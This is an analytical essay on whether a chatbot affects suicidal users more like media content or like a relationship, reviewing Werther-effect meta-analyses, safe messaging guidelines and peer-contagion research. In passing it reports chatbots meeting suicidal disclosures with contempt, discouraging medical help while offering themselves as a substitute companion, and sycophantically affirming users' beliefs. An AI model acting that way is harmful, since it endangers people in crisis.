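# Is a chatbot's influence on vulnerable users more like media exposure or a relationship?

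## The question and the ideas behind it

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Some chatbots are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Others are companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. People in distress turn to both kinds, and some have later died by suicide or been harmed in other ways. Several families have sued, alleging that a chatbot contributed. Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied how words affect people at risk of suicide, but in two largely separate literatures. One covers media exposure, or what happens after newspapers, films or websites present suicide in a certain way. The other covers interpersonal influence, the effect one person has on another through direct, mutual contact. The question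 is which literature better explains how a chatbot affects a user in distress.

The answer affects what a developer should build. Media research has produced safe messaging guidelines, which are rules for public communication about suicide, such as leaving out methods and including hope and sources of help. A developer who thinks of a reply as media can apply those rules to the text, add a crisis line and stop there. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared the policies that companies had published by February 2026. Under Google's policy, Gemini was to redirect a high-risk prompt to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Under OpenAI's, ChatGPT was to respond with empathy, and sometimes a calming exercise, while directing the user to professional care. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that cuts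 a conversation off may in effect abandon someone in crisis, which could itself be harmful. The warning makes sense only if talking to a chatbot is some kind of contact, which reading a magazine page that ends with a helpline number is not.

(Anyone in the United States or Canada who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have crisis lines of their own.)

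### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate, based on the company's own users. It estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the shares can't be added together. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of them was 1.2 million people a week.

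The user base has since grown, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. The share is harder to update. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the 0.15% figure in November 2026. If the share had stayed the same, it would now correspond to about 1.8 million people a week, though OpenAI has published no such count. The share may be different now, because the models have changed and the people using them may have too.

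Even the original figure is uncertain because, as OpenAI explains, a small error in detecting something rare has a large effect on the count. If 15 in every 10,000 users have such conversations, and a detector catches 12 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will flag about 22 people, ten of them by mistake. The count also leaves out anyone who is planning suicide but never says so explicitly.

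The estimate gives a rough idea of how many people a chatbot's replies could affect, for better or worse, at a moment when it matters. It also doesn't show that chatbots make people suicidal, because any product with a billion users will have many who already have such thoughts. Platformer set the estimate beside a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, which reported that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

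### The same words in three situations

A person who has thoughts of suicide and believes that they are a burden to their family might read the same short passage in any of three situations. In it, they read that the sense of being a burden is common in a crisis and can ease, along with a suggestion to call a crisis line or a trusted friend. In the first situation, the passage is part of a magazine article. In the second, it is a chatbot's reply to the first message the person has ever sent it. In the third, it is the chatbot's reply after weeks of daily conversation.

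Since the words are the same, any difference in their effect must come from something else. One candidate is who chose them. A journalist wrote the article for general readers, whereas a model generated the replies on the spot, in a way shaped by how its developer had trained it. Another is whether the words depend on what the person said. The article would read the same if its reader were cheerful, but the chatbot's reply answers a particular message and would probably have been different after another one. Finally, only the third situation has a history. The person has confided in the chatbot before, remembers how it replied, and may expect to return tomorrow.

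Comparing the article with the single reply therefore shows the effect of being answered, and comparing the single reply with the late reply shows the effect of a history with the chatbot. The second comparison is hard to make in real life because people who talk to a chatbot every day for weeks may well have been lonelier or more unwell than other users before they started. Simply comparing the two groups would measure that difference too.

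The example holds the reply fixed, but weeks of conversation may change what the chatbot writes. If most of the harm or benefit comes from that change, the main thing to explain is why the chatbot wrote that reply.

Developers already use a person's history to help chatbots interpret their requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, which may have appeared in a separate conversation. The company now has a model write short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to consider. The dispute is over whether history also changes how the person takes the chatbot's reply.

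### Basic terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan with intent. Clinicians grade it with structured tools, most notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. A chatbot's judgment at the first message can therefore be out of date by the tenth.

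A vulnerable user is one whose state or circumstances, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, isolation or youth, make harm from a conversation more likely. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behavior, especially an earlier attempt, and most chatbots have no access to that history. Another contributor is the belief that one is a burden on others, which the person in the example holds. Psychologists call this perceived burdensomeness, and the interpersonal theory of suicide treats it as one source of the desire to die. It may also be one reason people turn to chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or support. The reason they gave most often was not wanting to burden others. The users who most need other people may therefore be among the most likely to turn to a chatbot instead, but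 the survey cannot settle this because everyone in it had used AI.

Interactivity means that each message depends on the earlier messages from both sides. Responsiveness is the degree to which a reply makes the recipient feel understood, valued and cared for. An article has no interactivity, though a reader may still feel understood by it. A chatbot always has some interactivity but may have very little responsiveness. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a test of several platforms, includes a conversation in which a chatbot playing a therapist recognized the risk of suicide but responded to the user's disclosures with contempt. In another, a chatbot recognized the risk, declined to suggest medical help and presented itself as a round-the-clock substitute for human company. Both chatbots would have passed a safety check that covered only whether they recognized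 the risk.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that an audience member feels with a media figure who does not know or answer them, such as a newsreader or a character in a series. Applying the term to a chatbot, which does answer, is contested.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It arises partly from training, in which developers collect human judgments of which replies are better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the chatbot to score well on the predictions. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so agreement scores well. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, a paper on generative AI and health, cites research in which sycophantic replies gained users' trust and made them more confident in their existing beliefs. This is dangerous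 for someone who believes that their family would be better off without them. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with responsiveness, since both can make users feel understood. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how a skilled therapist acknowledges the patient's pain and gently questions the belief behind it. A sycophantic reply doesn't question the belief.

A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. Referrals vary in strength, and a phone number on a screen is the weakest form. Clinicians prefer a warm handoff, in which the first helper connects the person directly with the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety, but they leave open whether a chatbot could do this. OpenAI has since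 moved some way in that direction by letting adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support.

### What influence means when there are many causes

Suicide almost never has a single cause. Depression, trauma, legal trouble, isolation, substance use and access to lethal means all raise the risk. Close relationships, reasons for living and good care lower it and can protect someone even when the risk factors remain. Guidelines for journalists therefore include a rule against attributing a suicide to one factor. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a review of 15 studies from 11 countries, found that newspapers and other media followed this rule somewhat more often after the guidelines came out.

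A conversation's influence on someone is therefore their probability of harm with the conversation minus their probability of harm without it, in the same circumstances. If the difference is negative, the conversation helped. The difference also depends on what the person would have done instead, such as calling a friend or spending the night alone.

Influence in this sense can be large and still be impossible to detect in any one person's life. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die over the following couple of years. Suppose a product raised the number from four to five. Deaths would rise by a quarter, which would be terrible across a large population, but no one reading the five people's histories could tell in which of them the product had made the difference.

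Companies have an interest in stressing that harm to users has many causes. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks the public to reserve judgment on the lawsuits against it because the cases involve "many factors and circumstances". That is a fair point, and a public-health researcher would say much the same. But other causes do not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause or show that its share was small.

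### Three positions and where they part

The media position is that a chatbot's reply acts like any other content, so its effect depends mainly on what it contains. Research on the Werther effect (a rise in suicides after media reports or portrayals of suicide) and the Papageno effect (a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who coped) would then apply to chatbots too. The relationship position is that a chatbot affects its user much as another person would, so the effect depends on how it responds and on the relationship they have built up. The feedback position is that the influence comes from a loop in which user and model shape each other's messages turn after turn, which may lead both somewhere neither would have gone alone.

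Both sides can accept that both processes exist. They disagree about which one accounts for most of a chatbot's influence on vulnerable users, and the disagreement is sharpest on four points.

The first is whether being answered matters. If the media position is right, the article and the single reply in the example should have about the same effect. If the relationship position is right, their effects should differ, because a reply can make a person feel heard or dismissed in a way that an article cannot. According to the feedback position, a single answer matters less for its direct effect than for the message it prompts the person to send next.

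The positions also differ on repeated use. On the media position, the effects of exposure can add up, but the hundredth reply works in the same way as the first. On the relationship position, the hundredth reply would be expected to have more influence, because the user has come to trust or need the source. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in simulated conversations with adolescents, reports concern that warm, conversational design leads to unhealthy attachment and to pressure to treat the system like a relationship. On the feedback position, the hundredth reply would itself be different. There is some evidence for this on the model's side of the loop, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that many evaluations score one reply at a time. Such evaluations would miss harm that builds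 up as the user's trust or need grows, or as the replies change.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found 71 news articles about 36 separate cases. It cautions that such reports come largely from journalism and not from verified clinical data. Stories of long, intimate conversations may support the relationship or feedback position, as many readers will conclude, but they may also be overrepresented, because reporters choose what to cover and a months-long attachment makes a better story than a single bad answer.

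The last disagreement is about who is responsible. If a reply is content, the company behind it is somewhat like a publisher. If the chatbot is a party to a relationship, the closer comparison is with someone who encouraged a person in crisis or failed to help. Under the feedback position, the main concern is design, such as training that rewards agreement and memory that carries a harmful idea from one day's conversation into the next. American courts have begun to face the question. By February 2026, a court had grouped a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. This step was procedural, and the allegations still had to be proved.

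## The case that a chatbot's replies act like media content

The media position draws on about fifty years of research into what happens after a suicide becomes news, but the suspicion behind that research is much older. In Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the hero takes his own life over a woman he cannot have. Reports of imitation followed from across Europe, some involving readers who had dressed like Werther or owned the book, and several countries banned it. The evidence stayed anecdotal until the 1970s, according to *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization (WHO) guide for journalists. Then the sociologist David Phillips compared months when the American press put a suicide on the front page with months when it did not. Suicides rose in 26 of the 33 front-page months over a twenty-year period. Phillips called this the Werther effect.

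How much developers can learn from this literature depends on how strong the evidence is for newspapers and whether the reasons behind the effect also apply to a chatbot's replies.

### News reports

More than 150 studies have looked for effects of this kind, and not all have found one. The sociologist Steven Stack combined 55 of them and found an apparent Werther effect in only 36%. But a count like that weighs careless and careful studies equally and omits the size of the effect. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) tried to improve on it in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into one estimate.

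The team included only studies that compared the number of deaths by suicide before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. They excluded data from before the end of the Second World War, studies of a single subgroup such as teenagers, and studies of coverage that had spread a new method. They also excluded research on people who search for suicide online, because it doesn't separate those looking for help from those looking for something harmful. That left 31 studies, published between 1974 and 2019. The team rated each for risk of bias, found none at low risk, and based its main results on the 20 at moderate risk.

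Across 14 studies with a median follow-up of 28 days, suicides in the general population rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 8% to 18%. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies). General reporting of suicide, not limited to celebrities, had no detectable effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, with an interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise.

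The last figure is on a different scale from the other two, and it doesn't prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. The celebrity studies compared periods with and without a report, whereas the general studies counted articles. If each article multiplies the rate by the same amount, twenty extra articles would mean anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 17%. There were only five general studies, and their follow-up was much shorter, with a median of one day. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also point out that these studies included every kind of article, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

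A 13% rise in suicides is large for something as ordinary as news. The global financial crisis of 2009 was associated with a 6% rise, though over a longer period. After the actor Robin Williams died, the United States had 1,841 more suicides than expected from August to December 2014, a 10% increase.

The true average may be somewhat below 13%, because the pattern of published results suggested that some studies with small or null findings had never appeared. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias lowered the estimate to 10%, and so did dropping two of the three studies about Williams. Before-and-after designs also cannot prove that the reports caused the deaths. WHO rejects one rival explanation, that coverage only brings forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway, because no matching dip follows the rise.

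### Fiction and stories of recovery

There is less evidence on fiction. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found 12 usable studies, six on deaths and six on attempts. Only two of the six studies of deaths met their standard for the main analysis. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl, one using American data and the other Canadian. Together they showed an 18% rise in suicides among the young people the series was aimed at (9% to 27%).

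That estimate covers one series in two neighboring countries. When the team added the four weaker studies of other programs, the estimate stayed at 18%, but the interval widened to between no change and a 40% rise. For attempts, the estimate from the two better studies was a 33% rise, but the interval was wide enough to include a fall. *13 Reasons Why* was also an extreme case. Suicide prevention groups had objected that it showed the death explicitly, made seeking help look futile and suggested that the suicide might do other people some good. Netflix later removed the scene of the death. Because the series broke so many of the guidelines at once, its effect can't be traced to any particular violation.

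The Papageno effect is easier to test by experiment than the effects of harmful media, because researchers can ethically assign people to hopeful material but not to harmful material. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled eight randomized trials with 2,350 participants. In one trial, some participants read a newspaper article about a man who had come through a suicidal crisis with help from a crisis line. The others read an article by the same journalist, with the same pictures, about residents annoyed by a local infrastructure project.

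Six of the trials tested personal stories of recovery. Among the 569 more vulnerable participants, those who saw such a story reported less suicidal ideation afterward, by 0.22 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.39). This difference is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the story group had less suicidal ideation than about 59% of the comparison group. Across all participants, the stories had no clear effect on suicidal ideation and did not clearly make people more willing to seek help.

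Because these trials randomly assigned what people saw, they can show cause and effect, which death counts cannot. But they measured thoughts, not deaths, and followed people for four weeks at most. When the team added trials in which a doctor or a peer talked about recovery or seeking help, the benefit shrank to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The two estimates are too close to show that the speaker matters. Whether the speaker matters is still relevant to chatbots, which have no recovery of their own to describe and can only pass on other people's accounts.

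Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, looked for both effects in Toronto. They sorted 6,367 articles from the city's media market, published between 2011 and 2014, by the kind of story each told. They classed 2,882 as harmful because they described a celebrity's suicide, or someone else's along with the method. They classed another 355 as protective because they offered something like a message of hope or an alternative to suicide, and mentioned no death or attempt. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose after harmful articles, fell after protective ones, and barely changed after the rest.

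The result fits the theory so closely that it calls for caution. The analysis treated each article as a separate event, but harmful articles appeared about twice a day on average, so the four weeks after any protective article would typically have contained more than fifty harmful ones. The result is better read as a sign that the type of story matters than as a measure of how much it matters.

### Why a report might lead to more deaths

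Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms, and they matter here because a chatbot could set off some of them more easily than others.

One is identification with the person who died. Hawley and colleagues distinguish vertical identification, in which the reader reveres the person, from horizontal identification, in which the reader sees someone of the same age, gender or circumstances. The 2020 meta-analysis found that suicides rose by 17% after the suicides of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, many of whom were politicians or others with a weaker hold on the public. The comparison is loose, since the studies of entertainers also tended to cover a single very famous death. Earlier research cited in the 2021 review offers more support, because it found no increase in suicides when the public saw the famous person as a villain.

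Another mechanism is normalization. Repeated coverage may make suicide look like an acceptable or common way of dealing with problems. The main support for this is that total suicides rise, not only those by the method in the news. A 30% rise in one method could produce a 13% overall rise by itself only if that method accounted for about 43% of all suicides, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that a single method usually accounts for only a limited share. So something besides information about the method probably contributes to the rise. It could be normalization, but it could equally be identification, and death counts are not enough to determine which. An Australian study cited by WHO provides slightly more direct evidence. It found increases after repetitive stories that reported methods and reinforced public misconceptions about suicide, though it is hard to say which of those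 features was responsible.

The third mechanism is cognitive availability, or how easily a particular method comes to mind. The evidence for this mechanism is the most specific, because the 30% rise was in deaths by the method that the reports had described. Online searches for methods also increased sharply after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide in India, which is some evidence of a step between coverage and deaths. WHO adds that vulnerable readers may recall an image long after seeing it, during a crisis of their own. The harm may therefore come so long after the exposure that nobody would connect the two.

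### The rules for journalists and what they have achieved

The recommendations in WHO's guide, written with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, follow these mechanisms fairly closely. Journalists should leave out both the method and the place to keep a method from coming to mind, since a bridge or building can gain a reputation that draws people to it. They should limit readers' identification with the person who died by taking particular care with celebrities, describing the person's life and the loss to others instead of the death, and leaving out the details of any suicide note. To avoid normalizing suicide, they should not present it as a solution or a common reaction to hardship, and should write "increasing suicide rates" rather than "suicide epidemic". They should also keep suicide stories off the front page and avoid repeating them, because the increase in deaths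 grows with the amount and prominence of coverage.

Journalists are also advised to tell readers in every story where to find help, preferably at the beginning, but to list only a few services because a long list can overwhelm people. They should state the facts about suicide without first repeating the myths, since readers tend to remember the myth. They should also report on people who lived through a crisis and found a way to cope, without making them into heroes whose recovery seems out of reach.

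The guide is not a reason for a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide. WHO lists as a common myth the belief that talking about suicide encourages it, and says that an open conversation can give a person other options or time to reconsider.

It is harder to show that such rules save lives. The best-known success comes from Vienna, where guidelines for covering one highly publicized type of suicide led to less sensational reporting. Suicides of that type then fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. But suicide rates change for many other reasons, so a single city is weak evidence that such rules save lives in general.

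*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (*Crisis*, 2026) pooled evidence from before and after media guidelines came out. For each recommendation, the review calculated a risk ratio by dividing the share of media items that followed the recommendation after the guidelines came out by the share that had followed it before. A ratio of 1.33 means that the share grew by a third.

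| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Educate with accurate facts | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Don't reduce a suicide to one cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Don't sensationalize, romanticize or normalize | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
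| Leave out photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Leave out details of suicide notes | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

Journalists clearly improved on only three of the 13 recommendations that the review could test: getting the facts right, leaving out the method, and not blaming a single cause. The two largest ratios, for sources of help and stories of coping, are also the least certain. Journalists may have told readers where to find help three times as often as before, or they may not have changed at all.

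The pooled suicide rate was 3% lower after the guidelines than before, with an interval from 16% lower to 11% higher. Only three studies measured this, one from Austria and two from Canada, and their results varied widely. The fall was largest in the Austrian study, and clearest in regions where the press had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. In parts of Canada, some journalists had opposed them. The small average fall may therefore reflect how well newsrooms adopted the guidelines more than whether the guidelines work. Copying them is a sensible precaution for a chatbot developer, but nobody has firmly established their effect on deaths.

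### From newspapers to chatbots

None of the four meta-analyses includes a study of chatbots, so the case for treating their replies as media content rests on analogy. The best version of the argument starts with scale. A single model talks to an enormous number of people, while a bad counselor affects only their own clients, and the model's habits come from the same training in every conversation. If it tends to describe suicide as an understandable way out, it will do so in many conversations at once, which makes it more like a newspaper with a harmful editorial line than like one person giving bad advice.

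Small effects matter when they reach many people. Suppose that a million people a week discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, and that some habit in its replies raises each person's risk of dying by one in 100,000. That habit would cause ten more deaths a week. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even small effects can do widespread harm when large numbers of people can stream a series at any time. In their 2022 review, they also argued that recovery stories could be worthwhile despite their small benefit, because the stories are cheap and can reach so many people.

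The guidelines for journalists cover elements of a story, such as a method, a simple explanation for a death or a source of help. Two chatbot users will rarely receive the same sentences, since each reply responds to what that user wrote, but the same element can appear in many differently worded replies. A method is just as informative in a personal message as in a news report. If the harm comes from an element that a reader can identify, a developer can look for it, and the guidelines give the developer a list to start from.

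Chatbots may also suit content rules better than journalism does. Guidelines for the press depend on thousands of reporters and editors who may not have read them or may disagree with them. A developer can retrain one model or filter its output, and the change reaches every user of that model. Where the *Crisis* review found patchy compliance among journalists, a company could in principle measure and correct it within weeks. (What such rules would look like for a model is a separate matter.)

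The scale of chatbot use is a good argument for content rules, but a weaker argument for the media position than it first appears. A national crisis line also handles a huge number of conversations, trains its staff from one manual and tells them what never to say, yet people don't regard its calls as media content. Scale explains why even a small effect would matter and why written rules would be worthwhile. It doesn't show whether the effect comes from the content of the replies, from the experience of being answered, or from a relationship that many users happen to have with the same system.

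### How well the comparison holds

Critics have long pointed out a gap in the media evidence: death records do not show what anyone read. When suicides rise after a celebrity's death, no one knows whether the people who died had seen the coverage, and they may have been reacting to something else that happened that month. Researchers usually respond by checking whether suicides rise more where more people were exposed to the coverage. After a celebrity suicide that Austria's largest newspaper covered, suicides increased more in the regions where the paper had more readers, which is hard to explain if the coverage had nothing to do with it. The randomized trials on recovery stories also fill part of the gap, because the researchers knew who had seen what. They establish that a short text can change suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people. The individual-level evidence of harm is also about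 thoughts and mood, and the evidence linking coverage to deaths comes from population data.

A study of chatbots could in principle link exposure to outcome for individuals, which newspaper research never could, because a company's logs record what each user read and when. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because people who receive replies about suicide have usually raised the subject themselves and were therefore already at higher risk.

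That difficulty points to a problem with the analogy. A newspaper reader comes across a story that an editor chose to print, whereas a chatbot user typically starts the conversation. In this respect, asking a chatbot about suicide is more like searching for it online than reading the news, and the 2020 meta-analysis excluded online searching. Its 13% figure is also an average over whole populations, most of whose members were never at risk. The same words might do more harm to people already thinking about suicide, and the right words might do them more good, as the trials on recovery stories suggest.

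The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has challenged the evidence that fictional portrayals of suicide lead to imitation. His meta-analysis found no sign of it, and he concluded that such portrayals have no effect on suicidal behavior. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reply that the meta-analysis mixed experiments with population studies, combined outcomes as different as deaths and symptoms of depression, and left out several key studies. These complaints are fair, but their own positive result depends on a single series. The evidence is too weak to support either Ferguson's conclusion or the claim that fiction in general causes suicides. Much of what users do with companion chatbots is role-play, and a developer cannot assume from this literature that a sad story told in character is either dangerous or safe.

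Another reason for caution is that the same people have produced much of the evidence. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, Jane Pirkis, Mark Sinyor and Matthew Spittal co-wrote all four meta-analyses, and Niederkrotenthaler also co-led the writing of WHO's guide. Members of the 2022 review team had run every trial they pooled, although outside researchers rated the trials' quality. Such overlap is common in a small field and is not evidence of error. Domaradzki, who is outside this group, reached a similar view of the news research in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021), which reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the great majority point to a real, causal link. But a review of published papers inherits any bias in which results were published.

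Even if the effect is real, its size varies widely. In the 2020 meta-analysis, about 84% of the variation among the celebrity studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Grouping the studies by region (Asia, Europe, and North America with Australia) did not explain those differences. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues expect the effect to depend on how prominent the person was, how connected the public felt to them and how responsibly the local media behaved, so the death of someone like Robin Williams could have different consequences in different countries. They write that there is "no true single effect" for media reporting on suicide. The 13% figure therefore can't be applied to a chatbot.

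A more basic reason not to apply these findings directly to chatbots is that the strongest and most consistent one concerns the suicide of a real, admired person, and a conversation with a chatbot usually involves no such person. A user may ask about a celebrity's suicide, in which case the guidance for journalists applies almost word for word. More often, users are talking about their own lives. They then have nobody to identify with, and identification is perhaps the best explanation of the celebrity effect.

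The other two mechanisms can work without a death. A chatbot that describes a method makes it easier to bring to mind, whether or not anyone famous has used it. A chatbot that agrees that suicide would solve a user's problems normalizes it, and does so more directly than a newspaper could, because it is talking about the user's own problems. The media position is therefore most convincing on the narrow question of what a reply must not contain. There is specific evidence for leaving out methods, and it is just as relevant to a conversation.

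The media comparison is less useful for explaining the rest of the reply. Most of what a chatbot writes to someone in distress contains no method, no celebrity and no story of a death. It most closely resembles general reporting on suicide, for which the pooled studies found no measurable effect in either direction. If those ordinary replies do affect people, the cause may be something newspaper studies weren't designed to measure, such as whether the user feels understood or how much they trust the chatbot. Suicide also spreads among friends and acquaintances without any publication, and the relationship position starts from this fact.

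## The case that a chatbot acts like a party to a relationship

People who know someone who is suicidal are more likely to be suicidal themselves, even without media coverage. National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?* summarizes a 2026 meta-analysis of this research by Gavan and colleagues. They excluded studies that looked only at families or only at the media. Family studies were left out because relatives also share genes. The remaining studies covered 59 separate samples with just over a million participants, mostly from the United States and Britain.

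Among people who knew of someone else's suicidal thoughts or behavior, the odds of having their own were 2.77 times as high as among people who did not. The odds ratio was 3.22 when the other person was a friend (95% interval 2.73 to 3.79) and 2.21 when they were a peer (1.49 to 3.29). For acquaintances, the association was not significant. The association was about as strong when the other person had only thought about suicide as when they had died. These results are roughly what we would expect if the relationship position were right. If people were simply picking up the idea of suicide, it shouldn't matter much whether it came from a close friend or someone they barely knew.

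The evidence has serious weaknesses, though. National Elf Service lists seven of the studies as good, 27 as fair and 21 as poor, and its reviewer, Laura Hemming, wonders whether anyone can take anything meaningful from them. The good studies found similar odds to the rest, which is somewhat reassuring. But most of the studies asked about the other person's suicidality and the participant's own at the same time, and comparing the good studies with the rest would not reveal a flaw that common.

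Hill, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, avoided this problem by including only studies in which the exposure came first. The odds of later suicidal behavior were 2.42 times as high after a friend or acquaintance died by suicide, and 2.64 times as high after one attempted it. These estimates are close to those of Gavan and colleagues, so the order of events probably doesn't explain the association. But the odds ratios were not adjusted for other factors, such as earlier depression, and Hill and colleagues say they can't infer causation.

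Neither meta-analysis shows that a friend's suicidality leads to deaths. Gavan and colleagues found no increase in deaths. Hill and colleagues found that the odds of dying by suicide were 3.23 times as high after someone else's suicide, but that figure comes from studies of relatives. Deaths are rare enough that studies could easily miss a real effect. Still, the media research has evidence on deaths that the research on friends lacks.

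### Why friends are alike to begin with

Friends resemble each other partly because people choose friends who are like them, which researchers call selection. An unhappy teenager may get on best with another unhappy teenager. Friends also share surroundings, such as a school where both are bullied. Either selection or shared surroundings could produce a high odds ratio even if neither friend influenced the other. Friends may also make each other more alike, which researchers call socialization.

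In *Direct Socialization of Suicide Risk in Adolescent Friendships*, Long, Walter and colleagues (2026) tried to separate friends' influence on each other from the similarity they already had. They recruited 93 pairs of close friends in rural New England, with an average age of almost 16, and asked both members of each pair about their own suicidal thoughts, plans and intent at the start and again three and six months later. At the start, the friends' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.52, where 0 means friends are no more alike than strangers and 1 means they are identical. If influence were strong, teenagers with a high-risk friend should have got worse over the following months, after allowing for both friends' starting scores, but this did not happen across the sample as a whole.

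Among teenagers who had injured themselves without suicidal intent in the past year, however, suicide risk at three months did predict an increase in their friend's risk at six months. The effect did not appear over the first three months or in the other direction, and the subgroup was small, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The null result for the whole sample is not conclusive either, because 93 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect. But the friends were already similar at the start, which is a reason to be cautious about the odds ratio of 3.22 for friends. People choose their friends more freely than their classmates, so even if friends had no influence, selection alone would make friends the most alike, then peers, then acquaintances, which is the same pattern that seemed to favor the relationship position.

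Other studies give better reasons to think that some of the influence is real. Mueller and Abrutyn's *Suicidal disclosures among friends* used a national American survey that questioned both teenagers and the friends they named, so it could compare suicide attempts that a teenager knew about with attempts that the friend had kept secret. Teenagers who knew of a friend's attempt were more distressed and more likely to be suicidal a year later, while attempts they didn't know about had no significant effect. If the link existed only because friends tend to be alike, the secret attempts should have predicted just as much.

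Mitchell and colleagues followed 2,098 Americans aged 13 to 22, none of whom had ever attempted suicide, for two years. According to Psychiatric News' *Social Exposure to Suicide Attempts May Raise Suicide Risk in Youth*, those who had recently learned of an attempt by someone they knew were 2.78 times as likely to attempt suicide themselves. After adjusting for depression, they were still 2.43 times as likely. The surveys did not cover conflicts among peers or the quality of the relationships, so shared surroundings could explain part of the increase.

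*Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers* (Cuddy, Currie and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that is hardest to explain by selection. It uses administrative records from South Carolina to compare how students changed after a peer's death with how similar students changed over the same period. A peer's death from self-harm raised the probability of a self-harm diagnosis by nearly 50%. Deaths from assaults and traffic accidents had no comparable effect, so grief alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Some of the rise may reflect closer attention, because these students also made more mental health visits, where a clinician could notice self-harm. The study shows that suicidal behavior can spread among young people, but it can't isolate the added effect of personal contact, because a student might hear of a peer's death from a friend, a school announcement or the local news.

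### Why the two effect sizes are not comparable

The gap between an odds ratio of 2.77 and the 13% rise in suicides after news of a celebrity's suicide does not show that friends matter much more than newspapers. The 13% refers to deaths, while the odds ratio is based mostly on suicidal thoughts and attempts. The 13% is also an average across the whole population, whereas the odds ratio compares people who had a particular experience with people who did not.

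If 10% of teenagers who know nobody suicidal have suicidal thoughts in a given year, their odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.77 gives odds of about 0.31, or a probability of 23.5%. That is 2.35 times the original probability, not 2.77 times, because an odds ratio overstates the difference in probability when the outcome is fairly common.

The effect on the whole population depends on how many teenagers know someone suicidal. If one in 20 does, the overall rate is 95% of 10% plus 5% of 23.5%, or about 10.7%, which is 7% higher than if nobody did. If one in five does, the overall rate is 12.7%, which is 27% higher. The same odds ratio can therefore produce a population effect above or below 13%, even on the generous assumption that the whole association comes from influence rather than selection.

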